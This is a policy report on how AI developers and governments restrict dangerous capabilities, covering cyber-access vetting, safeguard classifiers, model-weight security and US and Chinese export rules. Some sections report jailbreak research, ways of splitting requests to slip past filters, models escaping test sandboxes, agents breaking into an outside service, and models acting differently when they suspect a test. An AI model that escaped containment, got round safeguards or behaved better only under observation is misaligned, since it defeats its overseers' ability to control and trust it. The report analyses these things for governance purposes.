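The inequality fits automated research badly because it counts attacks, and a research agent can do harm without attacking anyone. It does so by speeding up the development of other capabilities, such as hacking, so a government that counted the damage from those capabilities against automated research as well would count it twice. A restriction would mainly allow more time to prepare for those capabilities. On present evidence, there is a good case for keeping the weights of the strongest research systems secure, but a much weaker one for letting their owners alone decide what outsiders may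 learn about them.

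## How can a developer restrict who uses a capability?

A developer that hosts its model can check a request before it reaches the model, while the model answers, and after the answer is sent. Suppose a bank employs a red team, people who attack its own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester asks Claude Mythos to write a working exploit for a flaw in the bank's payment software. A thief might send the same request, so Anthropic has to rely partly on what it knows about the sender.

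### Six checks on one request

Before the tester can send anything, the bank has to join Anthropic's program for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the bank must give its legal name, address and registration number. These checks keep out anonymous users and make it harder for someone Anthropic has banned to return under another name, but they don't stop a dishonest employee, someone who has taken over an employee's account, or a criminal who owns a properly registered company. So Anthropic also requires red teams to have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. But the bank only has to attest to these precautions, so Anthropic relies partly on the bank being truthful.

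Identity checks are a poor test of nationality. Anthropic accepts a driving licence, which usually does not show citizenship, and it verifies a company by checking its registration and one applicant, not the passports of everyone who will use the model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the American order against foreign users in June by switching both models off worldwide.

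The bank must then show that attacking computers is part of its legitimate work. For example, it can offer a recognised security certificate or a scheme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It also names the red team's leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supplies evidence of the testers' skill. An impostor would probably find this harder to fake than an identity document. But the evidence about the team doesn't cover individual requests. If other banks run the same payment software, the tester's exploit will work on them too, and Anthropic cannot easily tell where the tester uses it.

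A classifier checks incoming requests for signs of misuse. For an approved red team, Anthropic relaxes the classifier so that it allows exploit work but still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware. A classifier is good at spotting an open request for something forbidden but can miss one that the user has disguised or split into innocent-looking pieces.

The model itself can also refuse harmful requests, including ones a classifier has missed. Training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's Astra, for example, accepted about one in twelve of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test.

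Another classifier can check the answer as the model writes it. This helps when a question seems harmless but leads to a dangerous answer, such as when the user asks for an explanation of a bug and the model writes a finished exploit. It does not help when no single answer is dangerous and the user combines the answers elsewhere.

Finally, the developer can keep records and look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose, with exemptions for some organisations. A review can expose a user who split an attack into separate requests, but by then the user may already have the exploit. Many companies dislike leaving confidential data with a supplier. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic and customers such as Salesforce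 and Stripe are testing a system that runs the automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage.

The checks work better together. Suppose a disguised request has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past all the filters. An attacker who can try 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance is about 2%. The attacker then needs another account, which is easy to get when an email address is enough but much harder when every account requires a verified identity. This example assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, and one who finds a reliable jailbreak can reuse it until the developer notices.

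### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, confirms that the latest versions of Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model. If the bank's tester sent the exploit request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 would still answer instead, although Claude Opus 5 now answers redirected biology requests. Mythos could write the exploit using the same weights as Fable if the tester had red-team approval.

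In a test before the first release in June, Anthropic found that Fable's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade them. Anthropic separately offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. AISI's result is more worrying because a criminal who expects to make money from a jailbreak can spend months on it.

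The classifiers also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the new safeguards are just as robust. If they are, and the requests were similar, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

Anthropic's clearest evidence that it can give different users different capabilities comes from tests of Claude Opus 5.5, another model it sells to the public with cyber safeguards. The model attempted ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, under the settings for each group of users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public settings blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for defensive teams blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The settings for red teams blocked none,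 and the model completed 34 of the 50, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.6% without any safeguards. The filters made no measurable difference to these tasks for an approved red team, so protection against misuse depended on choosing the right customers and reviewing what they did.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed.

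Anthropic restricted one group of capabilities during training instead of restricting who could use them. It limited the 5.2 models' gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. The company says this did not affect related abilities, such as coding. Even vetted customers get the limited model, and anyone who stole the weights would have to train it further to add the missing skills.

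### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic began by choosing the members of Project Glasswing itself. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries, in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Apple, Google and Microsoft were members. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* also lists NATO, the payment network Swift and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA was among those cut off after the American order in June, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos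 kept the preview version.

A developer can set up an invitation list quickly and watch its members closely. But Anthropic's invitation list, Glasswing, had about 200 members, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need AI cyber tools. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, to which organisations and individuals can apply, and moved existing Glasswing members to the program's top tier.

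OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also takes applications. In April, before the programme had that name, OpenAI was expanding its trusted-access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that a thief cannot copy over the internet. Organisations describe their security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI warns that a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

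| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What members may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigate attacks, analyse malicious software and confirm flaws | No default limit on the number of users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Write exploits and attack systems with the owner's permission | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations with permission to test critical systems, such as power grids | Carry out the riskiest authorised tests | 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
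| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test | Astra keeps the public's safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Write exploits and carry out authorised attacks | The strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval |

Both companies ask for more evidence as the work becomes more dangerous. They also ban members from passing on their access, although Anthropic lets approved firms use it in work for customers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand is delaying the Red Team decisions. Both companies' programmes turn away some applicants who need the help, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*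 that OpenAI has set aside $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support, with priority for groups such as water companies and local governments.

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use their models through "controlled, arm's length interactions" instead of publishing them. A developer would limit what people could do with a model and stop them from altering it or working out how to copy it. This is easiest when the model runs on the developer's own servers. In an early example, OpenAI offered hosted access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

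In the simplest form of structured access, the developer allows everyone the same safe uses. Fable works roughly this way. But such limits cannot make an exploit safe, because security testers and thieves want the same code. Glasswing and Daybreak therefore add user vetting to Shevlane's idea of structured access.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

This vetting and filtering can't stop someone who steals the model's weights and runs it on computers the developer doesn't control. If a criminal group stole the weights of Mythos, it could keep using the model even if Anthropic closed all of the group's accounts.

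In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing its staff to tampering with its suppliers' hardware. It also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
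| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A state that can mount a $10 million operation has a strong reason to try stealing a leading model, since developing one costs hundreds of millions. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, its highest security level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

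Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, limiting the number of employees who can access them and restricting how fast data can leave the network. If the weights fill two terabytes and the network's upload limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief who bribes an employee to carry out a disk avoids this delay, so a developer needs physical security too.

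Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. It has more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state-backed campaigns aimed specifically at the company, so the standard doesn't cover RAND's top two levels or part of the third. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's levels directly and recommends one for each of several dangerous capabilities. Both companies made these commitments before Mythos existed. The commitments describe the attackers each company plans for, which is much weaker evidence that the weights are secure than a report from outside experts who had tried to steal them and failed.

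### When the model is the intruder

Vetting and weight security are meant to stop dangerous customers and thieves. Neither would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test.

Developers try to contain models under test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that a program should not be able to reach outside. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

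This is a large improvement, though 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. The test was also unusual in tempting the model to escape, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. More seriously, the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it may escape more often in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour harder to predict.

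Containing a model requires measures that work regardless of who is using it. A developer can cut the test environment off from the internet, keep real passwords out of it and use a monitor that stops an agent before it acts. Anthropic's rules for red teams include some of this, since a red team's organisation must control what the team's computers can connect to. A developer needs to apply at least the same rule to its own tests.

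### Does any of this reduce misuse?

To measure whether restrictions reduce misuse, somebody would have to count attacks using any company's models, including open-weight ones, but a developer sees only what happens on its own service. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could count the blocked request as a success even if the research went ahead with a competitor's model.

Anthropic's strongest claim is that the techniques now protecting Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. This is direct evidence that a safeguard reduced one form of misuse, but Anthropic reported the figure itself and can count only the distillers it knows about.

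There is more evidence of benefits to defenders. Glasswing members found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in their own systems between April and July, by Anthropic's count. The company's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high severity. ETV Bharat notes that the figures rest on 33 survey reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The figures also do not show how many attacks the restriction prevented, or how many of the flaws the members would have found if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone.

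Outsiders have struggled to check even these results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws covered by an earlier report had been patched, and he called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". The security company VulnCheck examined Glasswing's public list of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies, although it considers AI very useful for finding bugs. Anthropic (2026) said in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Glasswing, partly because repairs lag behind discoveries.

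Independent tests of the safeguards are even scarcer. The main one is AISI's brief test of Fable 5, and Anthropic reported the result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depend on internal tests or on settings the public cannot use. It also found that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

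On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough". Anthropic had been working on them for months, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked, but customers had to rely on the company's own account.

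## What legal power do governments have to restrict a model?

Anthropic itself judged that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department overruled the company, using powers Congress wrote to control exports. Congress has never given an agency general authority to approve or refuse the sale of AI models, so the department had to treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export, even when the foreigner was in California.

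### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended both on 12 June, Asia Times reported. Earlier on the day of the suspension, it had received a Commerce Department letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

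The government's explanation was that hostile users might jailbreak the models. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials acted on a report from an Amazon researcher, which the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed on. The report described a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

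Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model.

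Neither account is impartial. The letter did not include the government's evidence, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic was right, the order prevented almost no attacks, because attackers could get the same help from a competitor. But Anthropic described only what it had seen, and someone who kept working on the jailbreak might have got more from it.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could resume using Mythos 5 without a licence. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government trusted its users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

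The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. Customers ended up with the same access as before, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

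Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government therefore got concessions with the order that it had not got with a request. It is much harder to say whether the order made anyone safer, since neither the jailbreak nor the remedy is public.

### What Commerce claimed it could do

The Commerce Department can control a product without adding it to its list of dual-use goods. It can send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The letter is confidential and takes effect without public consultation. In 2022, the department used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China.

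The letter to Anthropic was of this kind. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited.

One provision covers exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied it to nearly everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, so a Belgian accountant using Fable to check invoices needed a licence. The letter contained no explanation of how Fable or Mythos would serve anyone's military intelligence.

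The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits a new AI model better because it doesn't depend on finding a military user. But it still applies only if using the model counts as an export.

#### Does anything leave the country?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable a question. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border. If the engineer moves to Texas, nothing leaves the United States, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

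According to Harvard Law Review, answering a question probably does not release the model. When the department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a person who sees an item only briefly has not necessarily received the technology, and that potential access does not count as a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Someone using Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. If Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights, however, that probably does count as a release.

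The department's best reply is that access to a model might eventually transfer part of its technology through distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of software that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. Even if it did, it would justify restricting customers who send millions of suspicious requests rather than everyone with a foreign passport.

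The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer might be controlled technology. If a model gave a foreign customer the information needed to build a listed missile part, the customer would clearly have received it. This could support a narrow rule against certain answers, which is close to what developers try to enforce with classifiers. The argument doesn't fit the June letter, which named two whole models and no particular answers.

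#### The exclusion for published software

The export regulations do not cover software that its owner has published. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, since so many people had access to Fable. The argument fits Fable a little awkwardly, because the public could use the model but not download it. It applies much more easily to open-weight models.

Export law poses a greater legal risk to a developer that keeps its model weights private than to one that publishes them. Published weights are also harder to control in practice, and Khawam argues that export controls can work after publication only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

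The president has separate emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses them to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. These powers seem to fit hosted AI better than the export rules do. But Congress barred their use to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and an AI model's answers might qualify. No single American law clearly supports what the department did in June.

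#### A case without a ruling

On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in a federal court in Washington. It argued that access to a hosted model is not a release under the export rules and that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need to rule on these arguments.

The department did not concede the point either. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the approved users from licences for exports "including deemed exports", which implies that they would otherwise have needed one. Reddie notes that the department has repeatedly signalled over the past five years that advanced AI falls within its export powers.

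A company that receives another such letter will have to guess whether it is lawful. It could be prosecuted if it defies the letter, and would lose a few weeks of sales if it obeys. A doubtful power can be almost as useful to a government as a secure one if no company is willing to risk challenging it. Anthropic complied the same day, although it disagreed with the order.

### The rule that would have listed weights

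On 15 January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that covered advanced chips and added model weights to the export control list. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries, but published weights were exempt. Close allies would have had easier access, adversaries would have been refused, and other countries would have had quotas for computing power.

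The rule applied to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 39 days to reach that total. The government based the threshold on calculations because they are easier to measure than a model's ability to do harm.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The entry for weights is still in the regulations, but Reddie reports that the department does not enforce it. Without the rule in force, the department had no ready-made category for Fable and Mythos in June 2026, so it had to write to one company.

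The rule on weights would not have solved the June problem. It controlled transfers of the weights, which Anthropic had not sent abroad, and barely covered customers who only type questions to a model.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to thresholds based on computing power in general. They point out that the vision models in Ukrainian drones have only millions of weights, about a thousandth as many as even the smallest language models, and run on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ calculations would not cover these models, even though they help kill people every day.

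They would instead ask whether somebody intends to use a system to cause harm, or whether the system can already do so. Independent testers would keep measuring what systems can do, and would consider data and algorithms as well as chips. This approach suits a restriction on capabilities better, but any system that can write exploits for unknown flaws would count as weaponised, whatever its developer intended. Several general-purpose models on public sale might now meet that test, so a government would still have to decide which customers to exclude.

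### Are weights speech?

Any American licensing rule for weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The main precedent comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish its source code, and he sued in 1995.

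In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

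The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent. But in 2000 another appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Supporters of controls can reply that weights act as a tool and do not express ideas. Unlike source code, which people read, weights are billions of numbers in which nobody can find an argument. A computer sets them during training, and they do nothing until a computer runs them. The judges in Bernstein's case said they were not ruling on all software. In 2001, a third appeals court allowed a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that code is speech, but held that the government has more freedom to regulate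 what code does than what it expresses.

This reply is fairly strong when the government is worried about a capability such as writing exploits, which has little to do with anyone's opinions. It is weaker for a rule on what a hosted model may tell its users, because the answers are ordinary text and people have some right to receive information. Researchers also study weights, alter them and publish the results, so requiring a licence would affect how they communicate with one another.

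*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Judging by Bernstein's case, these protections should include narrow criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. They would be sensible even if weights are not speech. The June letter would have fallen well short of this standard, since it arrived without warning and the government kept its reasons secret.

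### Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), he had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive.

The order of 2 June told agencies to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities by 1 August. The director of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government networks, uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The developer and the government also jointly choose trusted partners, who get the model before the public does.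 These can include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

This approach has an advantage over a threshold of computing power because it measures what a model can do. Whether a model qualifies can depend on how good it is at breaking into networks, rather than on its size. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, and because the criteria are secret, a developer cannot easily plan for them or dispute the result.

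The order leaves the final decision on release with the developer. It expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that refuses to take part might find it harder to win government contracts.

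The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that order. The Commerce Department could therefore use other laws to demand a licence for Fable ten days later without breaking the president's promise.

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Keeping the cyber tests secret makes some sense, since developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, such as who can become a trusted partner and how a company can appeal.

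#### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee oversees both.

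The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), suggests only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". It also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards, which could raise competition problems. Plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

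The Accord's four controls might have helped with accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but they neither determine who may buy a model nor let the government refuse a release. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The European Union's AI Act grants a more direct power. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the European market, and can fine a provider that refuses. The law sets out the grounds and procedure in advance and applies to European customers as well as foreign ones. The Commerce Department lacked this sort of statutory basis in June, although the Commission has no control over sales outside Europe.

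### China's draft of 16 October

In July, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described reports that China's Commerce Ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They reportedly discussed simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, whether open or closed.

In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The list operates under China's foreign trade law and is separate from the country's controls on dual-use goods.

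Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six outright bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. A company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, roughly the number of weights.
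- It ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures.

The core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code and methods for training the model or making it run faster. Training on what China calls "important data" can also bring a model under the rules. Press reports differ on whether this is an additional requirement, but both the law firm and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) treat it as a separate way for a model to be covered.

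#### Three ways to measure a large model

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is the same as in the abandoned American rule. ChinaTalk estimated that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that number. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, did exceed two trillion parameters.

A model can be very large and still fall below the computing threshold. A common approximation is

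C ≈ 6 × N × T

where C is the number of calculations in training, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text, and T is the number of pieces. Suppose a developer trains a model with two trillion parameters on 30 trillion pieces of text. If the model uses all its parameters every time, training takes about 3.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, well above the threshold. Many Chinese developers save computing power with a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model at a time. If the same model used 50 billion parameters for each piece, training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The count of parameters covers both designs.

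A developer can avoid this second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten ranking is harder to avoid and, unlike the American controls on supercomputers, doesn't become outdated as the technology improves. But the draft doesn't name an official ranking, and different organisations' rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk adds that the measures include worldwide use and training efficiency as well as performance, so a popular but fairly weak model might need a licence.

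#### Attack tools and flaw-finding

The draft regulates some capabilities separately from model size. It would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, changes it to escape detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it met certain conditions (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)). This approach separates attack from repair better than a rule on whole models does, although a tool that finds flaws can still help an attacker.

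The draft also bans exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law, and of advanced agents for use in places such as defence networks. ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models and chip design are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property rather than to prevent dangerous uses. China added algorithms to the same list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

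#### Hosted access stays free

The ministry told reporters, in answers reprinted by the technology site IT Home, that the rules would not apply to foreigners who use a restricted Chinese model through an app, website or programming interface. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. If the Chinese company used its own cloud servers abroad instead, it could get an automatic licence.

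Open-weight releases would also qualify for automatic licences, and the rules would exclude technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exclusion gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

One requirement, which took effect immediately on 16 October, is that a company must register before it sells any of the 40 technologies abroad, licenses it to foreign users or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The last of these resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta before the Chinese government reversed the sale. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

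The public comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal said that the bans and licences were still proposals and that registration was the only new duty in force. The firm also warned companies not to rely on the promised automatic licences until the final rules confirm them.

### What the American and Chinese rules cover

| Measure | What it covers | Foreigners using a hosted model | Open weights | Status |
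|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ calculations, and advanced chips | Weights rule did not apply | Exempt | Repeal announced in May 2025; not enforced |
| US letter of June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence required | Not relevant, since Anthropic kept the weights | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| US order of June 2026 | Models that do well on secret cyber tests | No restriction | No mandatory restriction | Voluntary |
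| China's draft of October 2026 | Large or highly ranked models, some attack tools and other AI technology | Exempt | Automatic licence for new releases; public technology excluded | Draft, with registration already in force |

The American letter restricted hosted access, whereas the Chinese draft would allow it. A ransomware gang in a third country that wanted help writing an exploit could not have used Fable during those 18 days in June, but it could have turned to GPT-5.5, which the letter did not mention. Under the Chinese draft, the gang could subscribe to a restricted model online, with only the developer's own safeguards to stop it. It could also download an open-weight model once the developer had its automatic licence.

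China's draft would therefore do little to keep a general-purpose model from criminals. It would be more useful against a foreign company or government that wants a private copy of a closed model or to learn how its developer built it. It would also give Chinese officials a record of who is exporting what, and they could later make the automatic licences harder to get.

The Chinese distinction is easier to defend in law because someone who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology. The American theory covers more of the danger, since an attacker needs only the model's answers, but it requires companies to check the nationality of everyone who asks a question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

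Export law seems to work better on the computing power used for training, because a data centre can identify a customer that rents thousands of chips for weeks much more easily than Anthropic can identify the nationality of someone who asks one question. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power for its models and prefers overseas suppliers. The rule does not restrict who can use existing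 models.

These export controls don't apply to domestic customers, and a compulsory restriction on domestic customers in the United States would probably need a new law. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, but Crowell & Moring describe its main elements as risk management inside companies, better corporate governance and independent evaluation, much like the Accord's.

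## How long does a restriction last before others have the same capability?

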